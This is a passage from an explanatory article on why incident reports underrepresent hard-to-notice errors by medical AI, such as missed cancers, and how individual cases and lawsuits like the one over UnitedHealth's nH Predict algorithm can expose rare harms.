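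The number of failures is harder to determine, partly because records often do not show what the AI did. The 115 reports that mention software could be more or fewer than the cases in which AI caused harm. The software at fault may have been an ordinary program, and a surgeon misled by a wrong AI output might report only the injury.

The larger problem is that people can report only the errors they notice. If software marks a healthy spot as cancer, a further scan or biopsy will usually reveal the mistake. If it misses a real cancer, the patient goes home, and the diagnosis may come a year later at another hospital where nobody looks at the old image. Suppose a system makes 50 errors of each kind, and staff eventually notice 40 of the false marks but only five of the missed cancers. If they report one in ten of these, the vendor will hear about four false marks and perhaps one missed cancer,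 or none. It could easily conclude that missed cancers were not a problem.

Medtronic's monitors have the same problem. Software that suppresses false alerts can also suppress a true one, and a clinician who receives no alert has nothing to report. Errors in AI-written notes can go unreported for the same reason. Incident databases will therefore overrepresent sudden, visible injuries, such as bleeding during an operation, relative to delayed diagnoses. A system with no reports against it may be safe or may make mistakes that are hard to see.

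### What individual cases can reveal

Reports and lawsuits can expose harms that are too rare for any realistic trial to detect. If none of the 5,000 patients in a trial of an AI system suffers a particular injury, the true risk could still be as high as about 3 in 5,000 (the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval). At that rate, 200,000 patients a year would suffer about 120 injuries. One well-documented case shows that the injury can happen, and investigators can then look for others.

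They also cover conditions that trials leave out, such as a new software version, an unusual combination of equipment or a hospital that would never have joined a study.

Lawsuits can add evidence about what a company knew and how it told people to use its product. In March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota partly granted the plaintiffs' request for the insurer UnitedHealth to hand over documents about an algorithm called nH Predict. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that the plaintiffs accuse the company of using the algorithm to stop paying for rehabilitation and nursing care that patients still needed. The court did not decide whether that was true. The plaintiffs had asked for documents on how staff used the tool, what training they received and who supervised them, which a test of the algorithm's accuracy would not have covered.
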